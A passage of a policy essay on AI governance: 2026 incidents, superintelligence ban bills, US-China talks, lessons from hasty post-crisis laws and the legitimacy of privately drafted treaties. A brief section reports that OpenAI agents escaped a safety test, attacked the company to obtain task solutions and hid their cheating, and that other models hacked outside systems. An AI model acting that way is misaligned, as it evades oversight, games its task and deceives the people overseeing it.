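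Britain and the United States kept the two original safety institutes but changed their priorities. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both institutes continued to test models.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Rules that negotiators added after ChatGPT have therefore taken effect before rules central to the 2021 draft. The Commission had prepared the high-risk rules carefully, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

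### The incidents of 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become much better at hacking. For that reason, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations in April. In July, a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety test and attacked the firm to find the solutions to a task. They also tried to hide their cheating. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, and Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models hacked into other companies' systems.

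One institution prepared in advance did respond: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly had set up in August 2025 with no particular incident in mind. On 21 September 2026 the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Later that week Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

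The panel could speak quickly because it already had members and a mandate, but it could only warn. The new institution that 22 leaders and ministers proposed exploring on the same day had also been suggested before. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, had proposed an international AI agency in a 2021 book. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) repeated the case in early July, in response to a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman for a forum led by the United States. Five years of advocacy had made an agency familiar enough for heads of government to mention, though they endorsed no particular design.

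Koh and Walton (2026) argued on 16 September, in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, experience that most drafters of private AI treaties lack. If lawyers like him took up one of the existing drafts, officials would find it harder to dismiss as amateur work.

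### Two bills against superintelligence

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had already drafted it, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped with the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The first purpose listed in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The group describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

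Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, co-wrote the 2023 treaty to cap computing power. He was still arguing for a treaty in June, before the breach, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Without waiting for governments to adopt the 2023 treaty, ControlAI wrote a proposal that a single MP could introduce, and spent its time meeting legislators.

The breach probably didn't prompt the bill, because ControlAI seems to have had the draft online by May, with a note that supporters in Parliament would soon introduce it. Sobel had also worked with ControlAI already. On 18 March, Sobel and other MPs had proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and ControlAI had helped draft that amendment too, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The breach may have done more to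 build support for the bill. Three days after Sobel introduced it, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The government opposes the bill, and bills without its support rarely become law. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report that the government also rejected the emergency shutdown power, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. Ministers refused even though they had a finished text, a suitable bill to attach it to and a recent incident. Their objection is a reasonable argument for an international agreement, but they did not propose one.

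The origins of the American bill are less certain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September and cited the OpenAI breach. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

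*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes in its definition of superintelligence any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues uses nearly the same definition, but refers to humanity's destruction. The similarity suggests borrowing but doesn't prove it, because the bill's summary names no earlier draft and the phrase had been circulating among campaigners. The summary also omits the numerical training limits, the chip register and the inspections that make up most of the MIRI draft.

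The idea of a pause is easier to trace. On 25 March, Sanders had introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards (US Senate, 2026). His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, supported the bill by quoting the 2023 open letter's demand for a moratorium. In September, Sanders was therefore returning to an idea he had already adopted. The September announcement also quoted voluntary promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop development if their safeguards fell behind, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to them.

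Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January, but Trump would still have to sign it. Fortune also reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had responded to growing concern by ordering officials to speed up an existing law on independent oversight of AI companies. Like the Italian regulator in 2023, he could act within weeks because he already had the power.

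### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Nothing the United States and China agreed in 2026 can be traced to an AI treaty drafted in advance. The two governments have not published an agreement with clauses to compare with the drafts.

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to the dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reported. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders discussed superintelligence but not its definition, and that Washington had tightened its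 controls on AI chips just before the meeting. The two remained as far apart as the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests.

The most specific result concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or only that someone switches the system on.

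These ideas came from the two governments' own earlier diplomacy. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding in Shenzhen extends that principle to military decisions in general, at least as Bessent described it. Diplomats had also been discussing human control in UN talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

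This pattern fits research on trade agreements, which found that negotiators mostly reused texts their own governments had already accepted. Trump has shown no wish to preserve Biden's AI policies, but his administration ended up with versions of two of them. A drafter who wants to help Washington and Beijing could start from the sentence on nuclear weapons and work out the terms of a binding version, such as which decisions it covers and what records each side must keep.

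The Paris Declaration of November also leaves out a cap on development, the central measure in the private drafts. As far as the public record shows, the drafts have influenced bills and campaigns but not agreements between states.

### What a surprise can test

ChatGPT's release was a surprise, but it caused no deaths or market crash, and many officials saw it mainly as an economic opportunity. It drew attention to AI but did little to weaken the companies and ministries that opposed strict rules, and governments had months to respond. The measures of 2023 can therefore show where officials find ideas when they are in a hurry, but not whether fear would make them accept something they had previously refused, as a treaty on frontier AI would require.

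The measures were also mild. Governments mostly asked companies to register, test or report, and the only outright ban covered one service in one country for four weeks. The success of a reporting rule does not show that a ban on large training runs could pass the same way.

The incidents of 2026 were closer to a real crisis, since AI systems broke into other people's computers. But the economic damage was slight, as Amodei noted, and Trump rejected global regulation in both September and November. The treaty drafts may have gone unused because the policy window never opened in Washington, in which case no draft could have succeeded. Or the window may have opened slightly, and the drafts may have been too ambitious or too little known to be adopted. The first explanation seems more likely, because the American government also turned down much weaker proposals.

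Time is a smaller part of the explanation. Governments adopted the nuclear conventions after Chernobyl in about the time that has passed since news of the OpenAI breach. But Chernobyl had spread radiation across Europe, and the negotiators had guidelines to work from. An incident that does little damage, mostly to one company, is evidently not enough to produce a treaty, and people planning for a crisis should not assume that the next breach of this size will lead to one.

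The classification is also less informative than it looks. Five of the six measures from 2023 count as adapted, but Anna Jobin and colleagues had already found 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI by 2019. With that many documents, a determined researcher could find a precedent for nearly anything a government did. Like the studies of trade agreements, the search also starts from what governments adopted, so it misses the proposals they never took up.

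Researchers could make the next test fairer by listing the existing drafts now, with their dates, sponsors and main provisions, and deciding in advance what would count as using one. A copied definition together with the same threshold and voting rule would be strong evidence of use, while a shared phrase could be a coincidence. Six months after the next serious incident, they could check every draft on the list, including those nobody had mentioned since.

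## Hasty and overreaching rules after crises

Governments have so far responded to AI incidents with mild rules or none, but after a worse incident, frightened legislators may hurriedly pass rules that are more burdensome than the danger justifies. In several well-known cases, such rules came from proposals written before the crisis, so people who prepare AI agreements in advance have to consider that their own drafts could lead to the same kind of overreach.

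### How alarm spreads

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how this shortcut can turn individual mistakes into a national one through what they call an availability cascade. After a striking event, people who know little about a risk copy the opinions of others who seem worried, while some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to bring to mind, so it seems even more likely.

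Doubters' silence is especially harmful in a legislature, because a member who hears only support cannot tell whether colleagues agree or are afraid to object. Interest groups can also start a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein give examples from both sides of politics: environmental groups publicise apparent disasters to win tighter regulation, and businesses publicise huge damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

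*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) points out that the availability heuristic, judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind, can push people towards either action or inaction, depending on whether they can recall a relevant event. People who fear superintelligence can fairly argue that the public underrates the danger because nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. After a disaster, the same bias would make the public more inclined to agree with them.

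### A test for overreaction

A rule is an overreaction if its drawbacks are out of proportion to the risk it removes, judged by what people could have known at the time. The absence of a second disaster does not prove the rule was excessive, since the rule may have prevented one. The drawbacks should include any new dangers the rule creates. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What* that every precaution creates hazards of its own. A ban on AI research, for example, might delay a method for making AI safer.

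Suppose a rule lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from p₀ to p₁, and the disaster would cost H. The rule is worth its yearly cost C only if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × H.

Suppose an AI disaster costing $10 trillion has a 1% chance of happening each year. A mild rule costing $5 billion a year would lower the chance to 0.4% and prevent expected losses of $60 billion a year. A strict rule costing $50 billion a year would lower it to 0.3% and prevent $70 billion. The strict rule therefore costs $45 billion more than the mild one and prevents only $10 billion more in expected losses. Governments that considered only the strict rule would still judge it worthwhile, because it prevents more in losses than it costs.

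The answer depends heavily on H. If the disaster cost a hundred times as much, the extra tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 trillion a year, and the strict rule would be better. People who expect AI to cause human extinction can therefore disagree about almost every rule with people who expect costly accidents, even if both groups use the same test.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the research Congress ignored

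The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after investors learned that its accounts were fraudulent, and the telephone company WorldCom followed in July 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that same month. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) criticised four of its rules. These required companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, barred them from buying many non-audit services from their auditors, barred them from lending money to their executives, and required top executives to certify the accounts.

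Romano, a law professor at Yale, describes many of these rules as "recycled ideas" that campaigners had promoted long before Enron failed. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had taken up the idea again in 1999 and 2000. Researchers had therefore already studied the practices involved. Romano argues that they had mostly found no benefit to investors, and that Congress was either unaware of these findings or did not care about them.

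The research on audit committees is more mixed than her conclusion suggests. Of the 16 studies she lists, five found less fraud, fewer misstatements or less aggressive accounting at companies with fully independent committees. But two of those five made only simple comparisons, and one looked at independence combined with regular meetings. If legislators had read this evidence, they could reasonably have drawn either conclusion.

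The scandals had also weakened the people most likely to object. The share of Americans with strong confidence in big business fell from 28% in June 2001 to 20% a year later. The collapse of Enron's auditor discredited the accountants, and Republicans sympathetic to business faced an election in November. "It's hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy", Senator Phil Gramm said that July. The House and Senate bills had originally required companies only to disclose loans to executives, but the Senate replaced this with a ban on such loans without floor debate.

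Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and defended much of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They argue that the law changed corporate governance less than critics claim and worked mainly by forcing disclosure. For instance, a company can keep weak financial controls if it tells investors about them. The most unpopular rule made companies pay auditors to check those controls. In 2007 the audit oversight board created by the law relaxed this rule, using a power Congress had given it from the start. Most respondents to a large SEC survey reported savings of 25% or more a year.

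Law professor John Coates told Congress that Japan and the European Union had adopted similar rules (*Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, 2025). He also cited a 2013 government survey in which 80% of companies said the auditors' check improved their controls. Coates is not a neutral witness, since he helped enforce the law as the SEC's general counsel. His defense only partly addresses Romano's criticism, because he mostly defends the disclosure rules and the oversight board, while she attacked the four governance rules. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, took a middle position, arguing that Congress wrote the law carelessly but that the law seemed to have improved how companies were run.

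Researchers still do not know whether Sarbanes-Oxley was an overreaction. Coates and Srinivasan found the evidence on its overall effect inconclusive, because researchers can measure what companies pay auditors but not how much fraud the law prevented. An AI rule would be hard to evaluate for the same reason, since a company could say exactly what a cancelled training run had cost it, while the rule's supporters could only estimate the harm the rule had prevented.

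### The PATRIOT Act

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reports in *USA Patriot Act* that officials had sought many of the law's electronic surveillance powers before the attacks and met strong criticism. The White House had asked for wider wiretapping powers as early as July 1996, in a fact sheet that EPIC collected. Attorney General John Ashcroft gave Congress one week to pass his bill and warned that Congress could be to blame for further attacks if it delayed. When the Senate's leader tried to pass the bill without debate or amendment, only Senator Russ Feingold objected.

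Other old plans went ahead without Congress. On 12 October, Ashcroft encouraged government agencies to refuse more requests for public records. Officials had planned this policy well before the attacks, according to the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights.

But an old proposal is not necessarily excessive. The attacks gave people good reason to think terrorism was more dangerous than they had believed, so a power that seemed unnecessary in 1996 might have been justified in 2001. Bendix and Quirk (2013), in *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking*, judge that the Act as a whole balanced security and privacy fairly well, and their main criticism is of a power that almost nobody noticed.

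National security letters let the FBI demand a person's communication, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. No member of Congress mentioned them in the floor debates of 2001. Congress set an expiry date for most of the new surveillance powers but not for these letters, probably because they were in a different part of the bill. The FBI issued about 140,000 of these letters between 2003 and 2005.

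Meanwhile, librarians led a national campaign against another provision, Section 215, because they feared that agents would use it to find out what people read. Auditors later found that the FBI had obtained only 36 orders under Section 215 in five years, none for library records. The librarians were right to distrust the provision, although Bendix and Quirk call their fears baseless. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government had also used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans.

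A long AI draft could distract legislators in the same way. If Congress debated the MIRI draft in a hurry, members would probably argue about the ban on large training runs and the clause on military strikes. They might never discuss the technical body's power to decide which research is illegal.

### Resolution 1373 and the EU's data retention law

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the 11 September attacks, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted a few minutes. The resolution requires every country to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. Much of its wording on financing came from a treaty that the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. Only four countries had ratified that treaty by the time of the attacks, so it was not yet in force, but the resolution made parts of it binding on every country.

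This shows how quickly governments can use a prepared text, but the Council copied only parts of the treaty. It left out the definition of the acts covered and the guarantee of fair treatment for suspects, and it set no expiry date. Governments could then decide for themselves who was a terrorist, and some used their new laws against political opponents. Until January 2003, the Council did not clearly tell countries to respect human rights in all their measures against terrorism.

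Cutting off money for terrorists was a reasonable aim after September 11, and most of the overreach came from the protections the Council left out. Drafters of AI agreements should therefore put each protection in the same clause as the duty it limits, so that officials cannot easily copy one without the other. The MIRI draft restricts research in Article VIII but provides for regular reviews in Article XIV, so a hurried committee could adopt the restrictions and forget the reviews.

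The EU's Data Retention Directive followed the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. It made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. A 2002 EU law already let national governments require this, and four of them proposed an EU-wide requirement the month after the Madrid attack. The European Parliament approved the directive in December 2005, three months after the European Commission proposed it, and it became law in 2006.

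In April 2014, when the directive had been law for eight years, the EU's Court of Justice struck it down. The judges accepted that the records could help police to fight serious crime. But the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, whether or not they had any link to a crime, and it did not require a court or other independent body to approve access. Of these four measures, this is the only one that judges clearly found disproportionate, and they weighed it against people's rights rather than its financial cost.

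### Ready-made drafts as a cause of overreach

In all four cases, somebody had wanted much the same rule before the shock, and having a proposal ready helped its supporters act before critics could organise. Romano cites the historian Stuart Banner, who found a similar pattern in Britain and the United States in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. New laws on share trading came only after prices had fallen, when long-standing critics of speculation gained public support. But many falls led to no new law, and neither did the crash of October 1987.

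A prepared draft is especially likely to overreach if it was written for the worst imaginable disaster, because most crises will be smaller. A prepared draft may also have little to do with the crisis that occurs. Supporters of a stalled campaign finance bill got it through Congress after Enron failed, although Enron's political donations had not caused its collapse.

Rules improvised during a crisis could be even worse than old proposals, which critics have at least had time to examine. In 2001 Congress could have looked up why earlier Congresses had resisted wider surveillance, and in 2002 it could have read the research on audit committees. But in both cases the proposals reached lawmakers without the objections. Drafters of AI agreements could correct this by printing the best objection to each article, and a milder alternative, directly below it.

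These cases are also famous partly because people think they went wrong, so they cannot show how often ready-made drafts cause overreach. The nuclear conventions adopted after Chernobyl also drew on prepared guidelines, but critics usually say they did too little.

### Where AI drafts could go too far

Suppose that AI agents shut down hospitals in several countries next year, and that governments turn to the MIRI draft. Restricting research on better training methods would do nothing about the existing models behind the attack, although it might slow the arrival of more dangerous ones. It would also stop work that has other uses, since cheaper training methods save electricity and help small laboratories as well as reckless ones. If researchers could not publish restricted work, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the restrictions were still necessary.

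The rule on small clusters has a similar problem. According to MIRI, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents is roughly the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Inspecting thousands of such sites makes sense if a single secret project could kill everyone. After the hospital attack, governments could probably get most of the benefit by registering only the largest clusters. Like the strict rule in the earlier example, the 16-chip rule would then add a large burden for little extra benefit.

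Authority for cyber or military action is the most dangerous part of the MIRI draft to adopt in a panic. The Executive Council would review whether an attack on a data centre had been necessary and proportionate. But a review cannot undo an attack, and leaders would be ordering it on poor evidence when they were most afraid. All these measures may well be necessary and proportionate if the alternative is human extinction, but probably not after a smaller disaster.

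### How well sunset clauses work

Romano thinks it is unrealistic to ask politicians to wait until they are calmer. She recommends that emergency laws include a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. The PATRIOT Act is the best-known test of this idea. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, according to the Department of Justice.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
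|---|---|
| December 2005 | Postponed it to February 2006, then to March |
| March 2006 | Made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and extended the other two to the end of 2009 |
| December 2009 | Extended them to February 2010, then for another year without changes |
| February 2011 | Extended them for three months |
| May 2011 | Extended them for four years |
| June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then ended the bulk collection of phone records and renewed the rest |
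| December 2019 | Extended them to March 2020, then let them lapse |

None of the sixteen provisions ended on its original date, and the two that eventually lapsed had lasted more than 18 years. The deadlines still gave critics some bargaining power. In December 2005, a letter from 52 senators urging a short extension set off intense negotiations with the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Life for Patriot Act Is No Bush Win*. The 2015 deadline helped force the end of bulk collection.

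Critics achieved more in 2015 largely because Snowden had told them what the government was doing. In 2006 Congress had debated renewal "in virtually complete darkness", according to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, because the Bush administration shared almost no details. Some privacy advocates had always doubted the value of expiry dates. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2005) told senators that none of the Act's powers should lapse, but that judges should approve their use and Congress should get fuller reports. The Cato Institute calls the expiry date in a 2007 surveillance law a "pyrrhic victory", because the law that replaced it a year later kept the same bulk collection power.

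Sunset clauses may work differently in a treaty between rivals. Legislators usually renew an emergency power because they don't want to be blamed for the next attack, but in a treaty each government can refuse to renew. The United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, only days before it was due to expire in 2021. The treaty allowed only one extension, and it ended in February 2026 without a replacement. An AI treaty with a short sunset might therefore expire while it is still needed, while the national laws passed to carry it out stay in force. Drafters could reduce this risk by setting short expiry dates for the riskiest powers and no expiry date for the basic exchange of information.

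### Reviews, staged duties and milder options

Independent reviews can supply the facts that a renewal debate needs, if they arrive in time. Audits that Congress ordered in 2006 revealed how widely the FBI was using national security letters. But the results came out a year after Congress had renewed the Act, and in 2009 Congress let the audit requirement expire. The European Commission had to evaluate the Data Retention Directive, but its report was seven months late and relied on patchy national statistics. The Commission still concluded that the retained records were valuable.

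Britain managed the timing better. In July 2014 Parliament rushed through an emergency law to preserve data retention after the EU court's ruling, but it set the law to expire at the end of 2016 and required the official reviewer of terrorism laws to examine surveillance powers well before then. His report helped persuade the government that judges should approve the most intrusive warrants. The replacement law included that protection, but it also extended data retention to records of the websites people visit.

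Romano expects an agency will rarely recommend ending a law that gives it more power, so she prefers that an outside committee of academics, industry and investors carry out the review. The technical body in the MIRI draft would have the same conflict of interest if it had to judge whether its own research controls were still needed. Kuran and Sunstein would protect civil servants from sudden public demands and give everyone easy access to scientific information about risks. Governments could do both for AI before any crisis.

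Letting officials relax a rule has a better record than making it expire, at least in the case of Sarbanes-Oxley. The law's oversight board cut the cost of the auditors' check of companies' internal controls without Congress reopening the law. Phasing in the check also helped. The SEC repeatedly delayed it for the smallest companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, so they never had to pay for it. An AI agreement could begin by inspecting clusters of more than 10,000 chips and require a new decision, backed by evidence, before inspecting smaller ones. But companies would lobby to stop at the first stage, and in the meantime a developer could avoid inspection by keeping its clusters below the limit.

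Even when a milder option has already been drafted, it still needs supporters. In 2002, both bills already contained the loan disclosure rule, but the Senate chose the ban. Coates suggests that disclosure helps most if it comes before the scandal, because the public tends to demand harsher rules when the misconduct was hidden. He offers no data, but the claim is plausible for AI. If companies already had to report serious incidents and describe their largest training runs, officials could find out after a disaster which systems were involved and restrict those. Without that information, they would have to choose between restricting everyone and doing nothing.

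## Who may draft: the legitimacy of agreements written by small expert groups

Elected legislators passed the hurried laws that followed Enron and the September 11 attacks, and voters could at least remove those legislators. The most detailed draft AI agreements come from researchers whom nobody elected and no government appointed. This matters little while the drafts are only proposals. But if frightened governments adopted one within weeks, billions of people would live under rules that a few researchers had chosen.

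### Consent, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people may accept a rule: they had a say in it (input legitimacy), or it works well for them (output legitimacy). Vivien Schmidt later added a third reason, that officials made the rule openly and fairly (throughput legitimacy).

A private draft has little input legitimacy, because no state has consented to it. Governments could give it some by signing and ratifying it, provided their parliaments had time to read it first. Its results can only be forecast, since nobody can know how well a cap on training compute would work until governments try one. Drafters fully control only the fairness of their own procedure. They need no government's permission to publish each version, disclose who paid for the work, record objections and explain why they rejected them.

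A first draft doesn't normally need much legitimacy, because states spend years rewriting it. In an emergency they might have only weeks, so drafters who expect governments to adopt a text quickly have to do more of the consulting themselves.

The best-known drafts seem to come mainly from North America and Europe. MIRI is in California, ControlAI is in London, the Existential Risk Observatory is in Amsterdam, and the framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues came from a Canadian institute. None seems to come from China, India, Africa or Latin America. Most of the drafters are researchers or campaigners who already believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. They know the subject well, but few sceptics have tested their wording.

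Under MIRI's later draft, the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people, could amend the agreement for everyone. This power is easier to defend for limits on the largest training runs, which few other countries could carry out, than for the research bans and the limit on small chip clusters, which would apply to universities everywhere. A country that never joined could also face a military strike under rules it had no part in writing.

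### The investment agreement that collapsed in 1998

In 1995 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began negotiating a Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) to protect companies that invest abroad. According to the United Nations' *Lessons from the MAI*, negotiators saw this mainly as the technical job of combining clauses from existing treaties. They expected little trouble over the clause that could require a government to compensate investors for any measure equivalent to expropriation, or the one that let investors take a government to international arbitration.

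Campaigners made both clauses their main targets. An American company, Ethyl, had used similar provisions in the North American trade agreement to seek damages from Canada for restricting a fuel additive, and environmental groups feared that other companies would challenge other regulations. The clauses were common in treaties, but fewer than a tenth of the roughly 1,700 bilateral investment treaties were between two OECD countries. Rich countries had mostly accepted these duties towards poorer countries, whose companies rarely invested in rich ones, so letting companies from other rich countries use the clauses seemed riskier.

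Drafters of AI agreements could make the same mistake. Governments accept short-notice inspections of chemical plants, but they or their voters may reject them at data centres that hold commercial secrets and personal data.

The secrecy of the talks made matters worse. Public Citizen, an American campaign group that opposed the agreement, complained that information was almost impossible to get until a 147-page draft leaked in February 1997, three months before negotiators had planned to finish. Opponents then spread the text over the internet. Jackson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, a briefing for the US Congress, pointed out that governments often negotiate such agreements behind closed doors. However, the negotiators misjudged how much the public now cared.

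Developing countries would have been free to join the finished agreement, but only a few attended the talks as observers. Canada and some European governments wanted to move the negotiations to the World Trade Organization so that poorer countries could participate fully. According to Jackson, American negotiators objected that this would reopen what they had already agreed. Ministers suspended the talks in April 1998, France withdrew in October, and the OECD gave up in December.

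Secrecy was only part of the reason the Multilateral Agreement on Investment failed. Members disagreed over exceptions for culture, preferences within the European Union and American sanctions on Cuba, and business groups lost interest after negotiators left out most tax matters. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, argues that critics misunderstood what the agreement would have done. But people are more likely to misunderstand a text if they first see it in a leak. The OECD decides by consensus, so opponents needed to persuade only one government. The agreement was probably already weak, and the closed process left it with few defenders.

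### The counterfeiting agreement that Parliament rejected

The EU, the United States, Japan and eight other countries negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) to strengthen the enforcement of copyrights, trademarks and patents. China, the source of many counterfeit goods, did not take part. The negotiators did not officially publish a draft until April 2010, nearly two years after formal talks began.

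Fortune's *How social media killed ACTA* (2012) blamed the public outcry on the early secrecy and the vague text. Each made the other worse, because people who had not seen the negotiations could not tell what a vague clause was supposed to mean.

The European Parliament rejected ACTA in July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. By then, 2.8 million people had signed a petition against the agreement (European Parliament, 2012), and five parliamentary committees had opposed it (Jasserand, 2012, *European Parliament*). The vote prevented the EU and its member states from joining. Japan ratified ACTA later that year, but the agreement needed six ratifications and never entered into force.

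The European Parliament had fully supported ACTA two years before rejecting it, according to Farrand (2015), who attributes the reversal to public attention and participation. Lobbyists have more influence over a law when few voters are watching. Dür and Mateo (2014) found that the campaign against ACTA began with a few citizen groups that had little money. It succeeded despite strong business support for the agreement. Opponents of a limit on AI training would have much more money than those groups did.

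The privately written AI drafts are all online, but few people have read them, and most voters would hear of a draft only when a government took it up. In an emergency, leaders might sign it before opponents could organise. Opponents could then challenge it at ratification, perhaps a year later, when people were less afraid.

Closed drafting can still succeed. It did with the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, partly because other states could seek amendments before anyone signed.

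### A campaigners' draft and the nuclear ban

Outsiders have had some success drafting agreements on nuclear weapons. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and doctors from campaign organisations published a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a full treaty for eliminating the weapons in stages under inspection. Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations that year as a discussion document, so diplomats could discuss it there without their governments having to endorse it. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version in 2007, and in 2008 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, called the convention a good point of departure.

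In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, chaired the negotiations and produced the first official draft. The final treaty was much shorter than the 1997 Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. It bans the weapons but leaves most of the arrangements for verifying their destruction until a nuclear-armed state joins. Campaigners had by then decided not to wait for the nuclear-armed states. The model convention probably helped by keeping the idea of a treaty respectable for twenty years, but its detailed inspection plan, which must have taken the most work, had little effect on the final text.

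By December 2026, 101 countries had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons or were in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have the allies that rely on American nuclear protection. Around the same time, the members held their first review conference and ended it with a joint declaration, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but postponed setting up a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

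Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable, as earlier treaties did for landmines, but that could take decades. An AI treaty modeled on the ban might quickly gain a hundred members and still not stop any large training runs, because the companies that do them are in countries that would not have joined.

### Who shaped the Council of Europe's AI convention

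Researchers can study the drafting of only one AI treaty from start to finish, the one produced by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, according to GPPi. The United States was an observer without a vote, but other governments wanted its signature.

Sixty-eight people from campaign groups, universities and companies could attend the main meetings on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Governments kept them out of the group that wrote the text, although the committee's mandate called for meaningful participation by civil society. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a report that the United States had asked for their exclusion so that countries' positions would not become public. Officials told GPPi that a closed group would work faster and speak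 more candidly, since positions had been leaking. The group's documents were confidential, so the outsiders could not show them to their own members for advice, and they had little time to comment on the drafts they received.

| Participant | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Duties for public bodies only, and coverage of national security | The limit to public bodies by default, but not the coverage of national security |
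| European Commission | Companies covered by default, and no conflict with the EU's AI Act | Consistency with the Act, and a duty on states to declare how they will deal with companies |
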